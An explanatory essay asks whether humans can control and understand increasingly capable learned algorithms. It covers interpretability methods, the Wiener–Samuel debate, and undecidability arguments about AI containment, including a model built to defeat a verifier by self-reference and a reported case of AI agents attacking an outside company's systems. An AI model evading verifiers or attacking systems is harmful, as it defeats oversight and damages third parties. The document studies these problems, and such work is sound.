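# Can Humans Control Increasingly Capable Algorithms, and Must They Use Other Algorithms to Understand Them?

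## What does it mean to control an algorithm, and what does it mean to understand one?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, and a computer program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can carry out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the steps themselves. For the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, engineers instead write a training procedure that produces the program, and no person chooses the steps the finished program follows. People have disagreed since the first learning programs about whether humans can stay in charge of them, and they now also disagree about whether anyone can understand a large one without using another program. "Control" and "understand" each have several meanings, and the answers depend a good deal on which meaning is intended.

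### Written programs and learned programs

Sorting is a standard example of a written program. The World Today (2017) uses a deck of cards to explain that a sorting method should work for any deck, whatever its size or order. Snyder's (2015) lecture slides apply exchange sort, one of the simplest methods, to the list 9, 5, 7, 4, 1. The program compares the number in first place with each later number in turn and swaps the two whenever the later one is smaller. So 9 changes places with 5, then 5 with 4, then 4 with 1, and the list becomes 1, 9, 7, 5, 4. The smallest number is now in front, and the program repeats the process from second place, then from third and fourth. That takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons, and a list of n numbers takes n(n − 1)/2.

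Someone who has read those few lines knows, before the program runs, that it will make 499,500 comparisons on a thousand numbers and finish with the list in order. They also know how a change to the program would affect the result. For example, changing "smaller" to "larger" in the comparison would put the list in descending order.

People can understand an algorithm even when it performs a very large computation. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), quoting an article in The New York Times Magazine, contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked up to 12 moves ahead and assigned values to billions of positions, using rules its designers had explicitly programmed. The designers could hardly have predicted its next move without running it, since nobody can work through billions of positions by hand, but they knew how it chose its moves.

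A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and what it computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how a language model gets its weights. Researchers don't know in advance which values will work, so they start with random ones. The model guesses the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. People write the adjusting algorithm and choose the text. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes the process as "sort of growing" the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process,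 and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Training can produce an algorithm unlike anything a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the network's weights implemented a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

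### A network small enough to check by hand

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results to produce a new list, called the activation at that layer.

A hypothetical network has a vocabulary of four tokens and is meant to give positive scores to words of praise and negative scores to words of complaint.

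| Token | Numbers going in | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| lovely | 3, 3 | 6, 3 | 3 |
| awful | 1, 3 | 4, 5 | −1 |
| dreadful | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | −1 |

"Awful" goes in as (1, 3). The first layer has four weights, in two pairs. The pair (1, 1) gives 1×1 + 1×3 = 4, and the pair (−1, 2) gives −1×1 + 2×3 = 5, so the activation is (4, 5). The output layer has the weights (1, −1) and gives 4 − 5 = −1. All six weights stay the same whichever token goes in, while the activation differs from token to token. (Real networks also bend the numbers between layers, for instance by turning negative ones into zero. Here there are none to turn.)

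Suppose that partway through training the output weights were 1 and −0.5. "Awful" would have scored 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which counts as praise. The training algorithm would have lowered the −0.5 little by little until the score fell below zero, so nobody chose the final weight of −1.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. In the toy network, the direction "first number minus second number" stands for praise. No cut-off on the first number alone separates praise from complaints, because it is 3 and 6 for the words of praise and 4 and 1 for the complaints. The second number has the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem in real networks, where single units respond to several kinds of thing at once, which is one reason researchers look for directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*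 (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously defines a feature by its geometry alone and leaves whether any given feature means something to a person as a question for evidence to settle.

A neural network calculates its output one layer at a time. If x is the input, then a₀ = x, and each layer k computes aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) from the previous activation. The last activation is the output. A large model does this with billions or even trillions of weights.

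### Predicting, stopping and steering

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing about losing control of AI never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires a working loop in which someone or something senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, repeating until the goal is reached. The definition excludes foregone conclusions because a person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish without controlling the sunrise.

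People can predict the sunrise almost perfectly without controlling it, but they sometimes call a system "under control" when they mean only that they know what it will do. It therefore helps to distinguish between predicting what a system will do, stopping or correcting it in time, and steering it towards what people want.

A passenger in a lift can press the stop button without knowing anything about the circuitry. The passenger may not know where the lift will stop next, because people on other floors keep pressing buttons. If the owner has set the lift to skip the fourth floor, the passenger can stop it but cannot make it go there. By contrast, someone who posts a letter can usually direct it with an address but cannot get it back out of the postbox.

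Engineers have mostly used "control" to mean steering, which a textbook formula quoted by Chin and colleagues describes as making some output y behave in a desired way by manipulating an input u. Writers on AI catastrophe often care more about being able to stop a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for the practical ability to detect, localise and interrupt dangerous processes, with safeguards that still work when people need them. An off switch alone does not meet this requirement. Once AI systems work across many institutions and much infrastructure, people may be able to shut them down but still have to ask which consequences a shutdown can prevent.

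Correcting a system also gives people less control than steering it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an intervention as a change to one use of a system, such as a car journey or the selection of a job applicant, that is not meant to change the system lastingly. A recruiter who overrules a program's choice of candidate corrects that one decision, but the program will rank the next applicants with the same weights.

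Chin and colleagues define loss of control more broadly, so that people can lose control without a machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. That is a real loss of control over human affairs, but the three abilities above concern control over the system itself.

### What counts as understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Many claims to understand a model fall short of this high standard, to varying degrees.

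The most modest kind of understanding is being able to predict outputs. Someone who has watched the four-word network for a minute knows that "awful" scores −1 without knowing the weights. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), discussing networks that predict the results of experiments, calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep understanding. A correct prediction may rest on a causal structure, a stable but unexplained correlation, or an accident of the data. The same is true when a person predicts what a model will do.

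Describing internal states goes further, because it means saying what an activation represents. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off a model's activations. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, probes find correlations, and the network may not use what a probe finds. For example, the toy network's activation could have a third number that is 1 for praise and 0 for complaint, with an output weight of 0. A probe could identify praise perfectly from that number, but changing the number would not change any score.

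A causal account describes what would change if someone altered a part, so researchers have to alter parts to get one. Replacing the activation of "awful", (4, 5), with that of "great", (3, 0), changes the score from −1 to 3. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same operation in a language model. Researchers record activations while the model processes "the capital of Italy is", insert them while it processes "the capital of France is", and check whether the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". This test can detect what differs between the two prompts but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

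Causal claims vary in strength, and Joshi and colleagues sort them using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, that shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the conditions tested. It may not be the only mechanism, though, and the effect may disappear when someone invents a new way around the model's safeguards. The strongest claims are about a single case, such as the claim that a model that answered a particular prompt harmfully would have refused if its activations had been changed in a specific way. Joshi and colleagues think such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They also find that researchers often report correlations in causal language.

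Large models are harder to understand than the toy. Quanta Magazine describes cases where researchers had strong evidence that a concept was located in one part of a model, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by altering a different part. In other cases, researchers switched a part off and different components took over its function. Someone who disables a part and sees no change may therefore be wrong to conclude that the part did nothing.

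A complete printout of weights and activations does not belong on this scale, because an explanation has to leave things out. Quanta Magazine compares such a printout to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, which would still not be an explanation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) borrows an example about bird flight from the vision scientist David Marr. One can explain flight by the principles of lift or by how feathers, muscles and bones work together, and neither explanation gives the position of every feather.

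### How much understanding each kind of control needs

Stopping an algorithm requires the least understanding of it. A person needs a working switch and enough skill at predicting outputs to see harm coming. They need to understand more when harmful behaviour looks normal from outside, because then only a description of the algorithm's internal states could reveal the problem. The requirement also depends on how much time they have. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses "Humphreys opacity" for the inability to survey the steps of a process in time for the person who has to decide. In this sense, a log that investigators could read in a month is opaque to an operator who has ten seconds.

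A record of an algorithm's past outputs is often enough to predict its behaviour in familiar conditions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network succeeds on unseen data because of internal structure that forms during training, and that a good explanation therefore has to expose that structure. So predicting behaviour far from anything tested requires a causal account, and even that may give only the general shape of the behaviour. Deep Blue's designers had a full causal account and still had to run the machine to learn its move.

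Steering is the exception, because people can train a network without knowing its internals, as long as they have a way to score its outputs. The resulting network does well on the cases they scored. To have grounds for expecting the same elsewhere, or to change one behaviour without affecting the others, they need a causal account of how the network works.

### The two claims

As algorithms become more capable, people may still be able to stop them but not predict what they will do, so evidence for one sense of control does not settle the others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's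 AI agents, working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In mathematics, thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a computer-checkable proof that at first ran to 17.4 million lines.

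The other claim is that only another algorithm can make a complex algorithm intelligible to people. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* gives the usual reason, which is that a large network's behavior is spread across vast stretches of the network, with no separate module for a person to read, and inspecting its internals may prove impractical on its own. Researchers already use programs to turn activations into lists of concepts or plain text. On a mild reading, such programs are instruments that people need as astronomers need telescopes. On a stronger reading, the explanation itself has to come from a program, and people must either trust it or find some way to check it. Investigators faced the stronger version in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems. Axios reports that the investigators had so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis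 to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

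## Who first asked whether people could control such machines, and what did they disagree about?

People worried about losing control of machines before there were computers. In the 1860s the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would out-evolve people and end up ruling them, as the newsletter Pessimists Archive recounts, and he later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that engineers might build a working machine whose operation they could not satisfactorily describe, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little of what went on inside it. In 1951 he warned that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

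Turing's remark leaves open how anyone would know which moments were strategic. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made that problem central to a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The journal *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960 and a rebuttal in September by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the program that was Wiener's best example. Automation was spreading fast. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

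### Wiener's argument

Wiener first worried about what people would do to each other with machines. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes his 1950 warning that some people might use machines, which are "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over the rest. A decade later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from it, that they could always interfere with a machine and change what it was doing. He pointed to programs that played checkers (draughts) as evidence.

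The simplest such program gives weights to things like captured pieces and freedom to move, then plays the legal move with the highest total score. Suppose a captured piece is worth 6 points and each extra available move is worth 1. A capture that loses three available moves scores 6 − 3 = 3, and a quiet move that gains two scores 2, so the program captures. An opponent who notices this can keep offering pieces as bait. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games and looks for weights that fit the wins better than the losses. If it lowers the value of a piece from 6 to 4, the capture scores only 1 and the quiet move still scores 2, so the program refuses the bait even though the programmer never told it to.

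Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play these programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. They remained clumsy in the endgame because they used the same weights at every stage. He concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The programmer could indeed no longer foresee the moves, but could still switch the machine off and had chosen its goal.

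Wiener defined learning broadly in his later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and it learns if the rule changes in ways that tend to improve its performance by a fixed criterion. Training a language model fits this definition, with the likelihood the model assigns to the right next word as the criterion.

In the next step of his 1960 argument, Wiener conceded that people can perhaps understand the behaviour of any machine they are able to build, sooner or later. His argument does not need the mathematical proofs about what nobody can ever determine about programs. But understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, perhaps years or generations later, when criticism is useless. So to ward off disaster, people have to develop their understanding at the same pace as the machine's performance. Wiener compared this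 to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

To control a machine, people must be able to notice a problem, work out what it means and act on it before the damage is irreversible. A faster machine gives them less time to do this. Wiener said that the machine does not have to be more intelligent than people for this to be a problem. Nuclear weapons provided an example in those same years. Hong writes that when bombers carried the bombs, an American president had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, the president had a few minutes to decide and could not recall them after launch.

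An off switch does not remove the difficulty, because people need information to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound. The patient still cannot stand up, because without signals about the body's position, the patient cannot tell that a fall is coming. People who cannot keep up with the data a machine is working on may likewise learn too late that they should have turned it off. By contrast, Hong recounts that when the automatic control of John Glenn's spacecraft began to malfunction, the astronaut insisted on flying it by hand, which he could do because he knew of the fault while he still had time to take over.

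Wiener's best-known point, that machines may pursue goals too literally, follows from this one. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as consolation from a factory whose machinery has killed his son. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also expected that learning machines would one day help fight a push-button war. Because they could not learn from real nuclear wars, they would have to train on war games. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country.

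He concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Writers often quote this advice without the condition. Where people can step in, they can start with a rough goal and correct it as they go. The slower they are to notice a mistake, the more exactly they have to state the goal at the outset.

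Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker. He argued that slaveholders want slaves to be intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he supposed, must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The slave has wishes that conflict with the master's, but Wiener did not show that a machine has any. The comparison still supports a more modest point, that someone who employs an adviser because the adviser knows more is badly placed to notice when the advice is wrong.

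### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie and has no will. In the central passage, which appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He held that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He also restated the belief Wiener had called a popular error, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and the full sentence, printed by Pessimists Archive, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

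Samuel knew the checkers program better than anyone, and it supports his view more than Wiener's account suggests. The program began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, but he could explain its play in terms of goals and subgoals. The overall goal was to leave the opponent without a legal move, and the subgoals marked progress towards that. Refusing bait, in the invented example above, is a subsidiary intention of this kind. The program derives it from the aim of winning, using a rule for adjusting weights, and the programmer chose the aim, the rule and the list of things to weigh. Notes on an annotated copy of Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, add that a version relying on rote learning could not find the fastest way to win, so Samuel had to give it "a sense of direction".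 Even then, experienced players complained that the program lacked any sustained strategy.

Samuel thought people had little to fear from computers, even as they became more capable. In 1962 he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, an article about tasks that people should hand over to machines. Samuel (1981) reviewed one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s and noted that computers already handled information far better than Wiener had expected. He expected computers to take over many more tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. But he considered Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He thought Wiener's early paper was still right that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity in material form, with no independent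 will behind them.

### What learned systems do to Samuel's premises

The weakest premise today is that someone must instruct a machine how to proceed. The small network that learned modular addition used a Fourier transform, though nobody programmed it to. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions is also harder to defend. He had chosen the factors his program weighed, so a person could read a changed weight as "pieces now matter less", but the billions of weights in a language model have no such labels. A tendency that improves the score during training can become part of the model without anyone specifying it, and an engineer will not find it by rereading the training code.

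The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is still true in one sense. The training procedure, the text, the random starting weights, the user's prompt and any random choices along the way together fix what a model produces. This explains where the model's behaviour comes from, but people who want to stay in control need to know what they can foresee. The definition of pi, for example, fixes its millionth digit, but nobody knew that digit until someone calculated it.

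Samuel's claim that machines have no will still holds, at least in that adjusting weights to improve a score doesn't require one. His insistence on human responsibility also holds, because people still choose the procedure, the text and the uses of the result. Neither point answers the argument about time, because the bottle factory has no will and its owner chose its target. If a machine only carries out what people put into it, an owner who puts in the wrong target will get what that target specifies until someone notices. Wiener partly agreed with Samuel about where the fault lies. He told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

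So Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener asked whether people would find out in time what it was doing. Samuel's answer most weakens Wiener's comparison with slavery, the only part of his argument that requires machines to have wishes of their own.

Pessimists Archive objects instead that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. In the 1940s he had predicted mass unemployment, and Samuel thought him badly wrong about how soon automatic factories would arrive. This is good evidence against Wiener as a forecaster. The argument about time, however, applies only where a machine acts faster than people can understand it and they cannot undo the damage. Most early business computing was not like that. A clerk could correct a faulty payroll run the following week. People can also learn much about a machine by testing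 it before they rely on it. Wiener's war-game example shows the limit of testing, which gives little warning of what will happen in conditions unlike those of the test.

### Asking the machine, or refusing to

The British mathematician I. J. Good was more hopeful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good therefore thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that writers often omit this condition, along with the essay's opening sentence, which says that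 human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The proviso is an early form of the idea that people need machines to control machines, and it is circular. The machine's advice on control is useful only if the machine is docile, and people would have to establish that without relying on its advice.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, doubted that people understood even the large programs they had written by hand. Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that when a compulsive programmer keeps adding to a program without a plan, it becomes an "amorphous collection of processes" that interact almost by chance, and changing one part makes another collapse. In a chapter on incomprehensible programs in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he extended the point to big systems that teams build over many years. By the time such a system is in use, many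 of its programmers have moved on, and no one person or small team understands it. The difference between written and learned programs is therefore less sharp than it seems from a ten-line sorting program. Someone could in principle read every instruction in a very large written program, but perhaps not in time to pass Wiener's test.

Weizenbaum also saw why people might keep such a system anyway. Rough Type's *Eliza’s world* quotes him as writing that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once people have integrated it thoroughly enough. Even if the off switch works, using it may then do too much harm. His remedy was to limit what computers are used for. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted to keep away from computers, and gives the incomprehensibility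 of large AI programs as a particular reason.

By 2014 researchers had many proposals for controlling a machine more intelligent than people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted them into two groups in his book *Superintelligence*. Some limit what a system can do, and others shape what it is motivated to do. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes a proposal of each kind. An "oracle" only answers questions with true or false, while "friendly AI" has human values built in from the start. The oracle addresses Wiener's worry about speed, because nothing happens until a person has read the answer and acted on it. Friendly AI addresses his worry about purposes. But if people cannot check an oracle's reasoning before they need the answer, they have to take it on trust. And if nobody will be able to correct a friendly AI's values later, its designers have to get them right at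 the start.

People can meet Wiener's condition by slowing the machine down or by understanding it faster. Slowing it down removes much of the reason for using it, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* warns that governments and companies may loosen their controls to get ahead of rivals. People cannot read or think much faster than they did in 1960, so any large gain in speed has to come from machines that watch, summarise and explain other machines. Such help is worth wanting, but the helper is also a fast machine, and people may find out how it reached its report only after they have acted on it. The report may also be wrong, and Wiener's patient, who falls because the nerves send no signals, would also fall if the signals were prompt but wrong.

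## Does mathematics prove that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Wiener's argument about time is compatible with people eventually understanding any machine they can build. A stronger argument is that no amount of time would be enough. Mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that no procedure, however long it runs, can answer certain questions about every program, and some writers conclude that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI. The theorems are correct, but writers disagree about whether their assumptions fit the systems people build, and about how much control depends on the kind of certainty the theorems rule out.

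### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches exactly 0 will stop if it starts with 6. If it starts with 7, it goes from 1 to −1 and runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any program will stop on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

In a modern version of the argument, suppose someone has written a program called Halts that can always tell whether a given program will stop on a given input. Anyone could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program, uses Halts to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong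 either way, and the same argument applies to any other program meant to do what Halts does. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. Many individual cases are still easy, like the two above.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the same answers as another program. His theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so anyone can still check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines. Safety is a property of behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trick would work against an AI verifier. Someone builds a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code and produces an unacceptable output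 whenever the verdict is "aligned".

Both theorems assume that programs can use unlimited memory, and both concern a method that has to be right about all of them.

### The proof that containment is incomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to an AI far more intelligent than any person. It models the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to the result. By the paper's definition, people can contain the AI if they have a strategy that stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise.

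The proof uses three short functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. It must always finish, make no mistakes and do no harm itself, so it has to work out the consequences in isolation from the world. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. HaltHarm(T, I) runs a program T on an input I, then runs HarmHumans(), a command that harms people and finishes in finite time.

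T is a pure calculation with no effect on the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its second line, which happens only if T stops. With the subtracting program as T, an input of 6 leads to harm, but an input of 7 does not, because the first line never finishes. Anyone with a working Harm function could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether T stops on I, they would compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) and read TRUE as "stops" and FALSE as "runs for ever". Turing proved that no such method can exist, so Harm cannot exist either. Alfonseca and colleagues state this result as Theorem 1, which says that the harming problem is undecidable.

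Theorem 1 is about all programs, but a superintelligence would be one program, so Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption to connect the two. They say that because R and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and D must include every input such a machine could run. R's language must also contain HarmHumans(). A single fixed R could then meet any T and any I in the world around it, so the difficulty moves from the choice of program to the choice of input. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

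Control has to decide before R starts. A monitor that predicts nothing could contain HaltHarm quite well by letting T run and cutting the power if the program ever reached HarmHumans(). That works because all the harm in the proof comes from one labelled command. Real harm more often comes from ordinary actions, such as sending a message or starting another program, whose effects appear later. Blocking such actions in time requires predicting their effects. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, interprets the theorem as covering decisions made while a system is running. That is right where the effects of an action depend on further open-ended computation.

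The definition also requires Control to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, a controller that disabled everything would succeed. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that in practice people will have to accept tests with a small but nonzero error rate.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system,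 do what their designers specified.

Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw this objection, so they added the assumption about simulating any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. An AI that can run any program also need not run every program it encounters. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

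This reply refutes the claim that nobody could ever show an advanced AI to be safe, but it is less reassuring about today's systems. Many AI agents write and run their own code and would be much less useful without that ability, although their operators can limit the time and permissions of each run. A trained network is also a particular program, but nobody designed its steps to be easy to check. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

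Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted designs cannot help with superintelligence. They write that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, works only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. Problems like epidemics and climate change, they argue, would need something more general. They may be right, but this is a judgment about what useful AI requires, and their paper does not prove it.

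### A checker that approves only what it can prove

A checker can avoid approving any harmful program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. Suppose programs control a dam, take no outside input and have one dangerous command, FLOOD. The checker approves any program whose text does not contain FLOOD. It simulates every other program for up to 1,000 steps, approves those that finish without executing FLOOD, and rejects the rest.

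| Program | Would it flood? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the time for ever | No | Approved | No FLOOD in the text |
| Counts to 10, floods if the count is wrong | No | Approved | Finishes in the simulation |
| Counts to 10, then floods | Yes | Rejected | Reaches FLOOD |
| Counts to 5,000, floods if the count is wrong | No | Rejected | Runs out of steps |
| Looks for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis, floods if it finds one | No | Rejected | Runs out of steps |

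This checker always gives an answer and never lets a flood through, but it rejects the harmless programs in the last two rows. Raising the limit to 10,000 steps would let it approve the program that counts to 5,000. No limit would let it approve the last program, which tests whole numbers one at a time using a restatement of the Riemann hypothesis. That program is harmless only because the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew until 2026. The owner could add a rule that accepts a proof of safety supplied with a program, and this program would then pass. But however many rules the owner adds, the checker will still reject some harmless programs, because a checker that approved all the harmless programs and no others would be equivalent to the impossible Harm function.

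How much this matters depends on whether people need the programs they lose. The engineer who wrote the program that counts to 5,000 could delete the line containing FLOOD and submit the program again.

Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI for this kind of checking from the start, by combining parts with a proven property only in ways that preserve it. An ordinary feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through the layers once, always finishes, so if its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs. But a prompt of 40 characters, at eight bits each, allows about 10^96 inputs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A more practical option is a filter, in which a judge program examines each output and replaces any that fails with a fixed acceptable answer. Every output of the combined system is then guaranteed to pass the check, though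 the system runs more slowly and some of its answers are useless.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is defining that judge. The guarantee also no longer holds when the model runs in an open-ended loop, as it does in an AI agent, unless a step counter or something similar forces the loop to end.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

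Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks partial control of this kind is unlikely to be enough. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that humanity cannot remain fully and safely in control of a superior form of intelligence while benefiting from it. He points out that researchers work on this problem without any proof that it has a solution. He grants that people can completely control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also handle the easier cases. He thinks the best people can hope for is safer AI that is never 100% safe, and he doesn't consider that sufficient when human extinction is at stake.

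A method for controlling self-improving superintelligence, the worst case, would also work for simpler systems, but a proof that no such method exists would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. The lack of a proof that control is possible also settles little, because people have controlled many things without first proving that they could. The argument therefore depends mostly on the standard of 100%. Nobody can meet that standard for a nuclear arsenal or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, but how well people run them still makes a large difference.

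Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses a similarly strict definition of complete control, which requires fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Some of the paper's arguments are too weak to support the claim that containment is impossible. For example, an AI cannot consistently carry out the order "Disobey this order", but that does not prevent it from obeying orders that make sense. A better argument uses Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about themselves. An AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good runs into contradictions if it tries to prove that a more powerful successor will always act well. Haider reaches a milder conclusion than the title suggests, that people should put their effort into managing risk rather than into perfect containment.

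### Finite machines of every size

Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem can be solved for any one of them, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. A larger machine can therefore run the smaller machine's computation until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will loop forever.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to close this loophole with a theorem that Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can write a logical sentence describing a full run of a Turing machine, from start to halt, on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite grid fits the sentence exactly when the machine halts. No method can recognise every machine that never halts, so no method can always recognise when no finite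 grid fits such a sentence.

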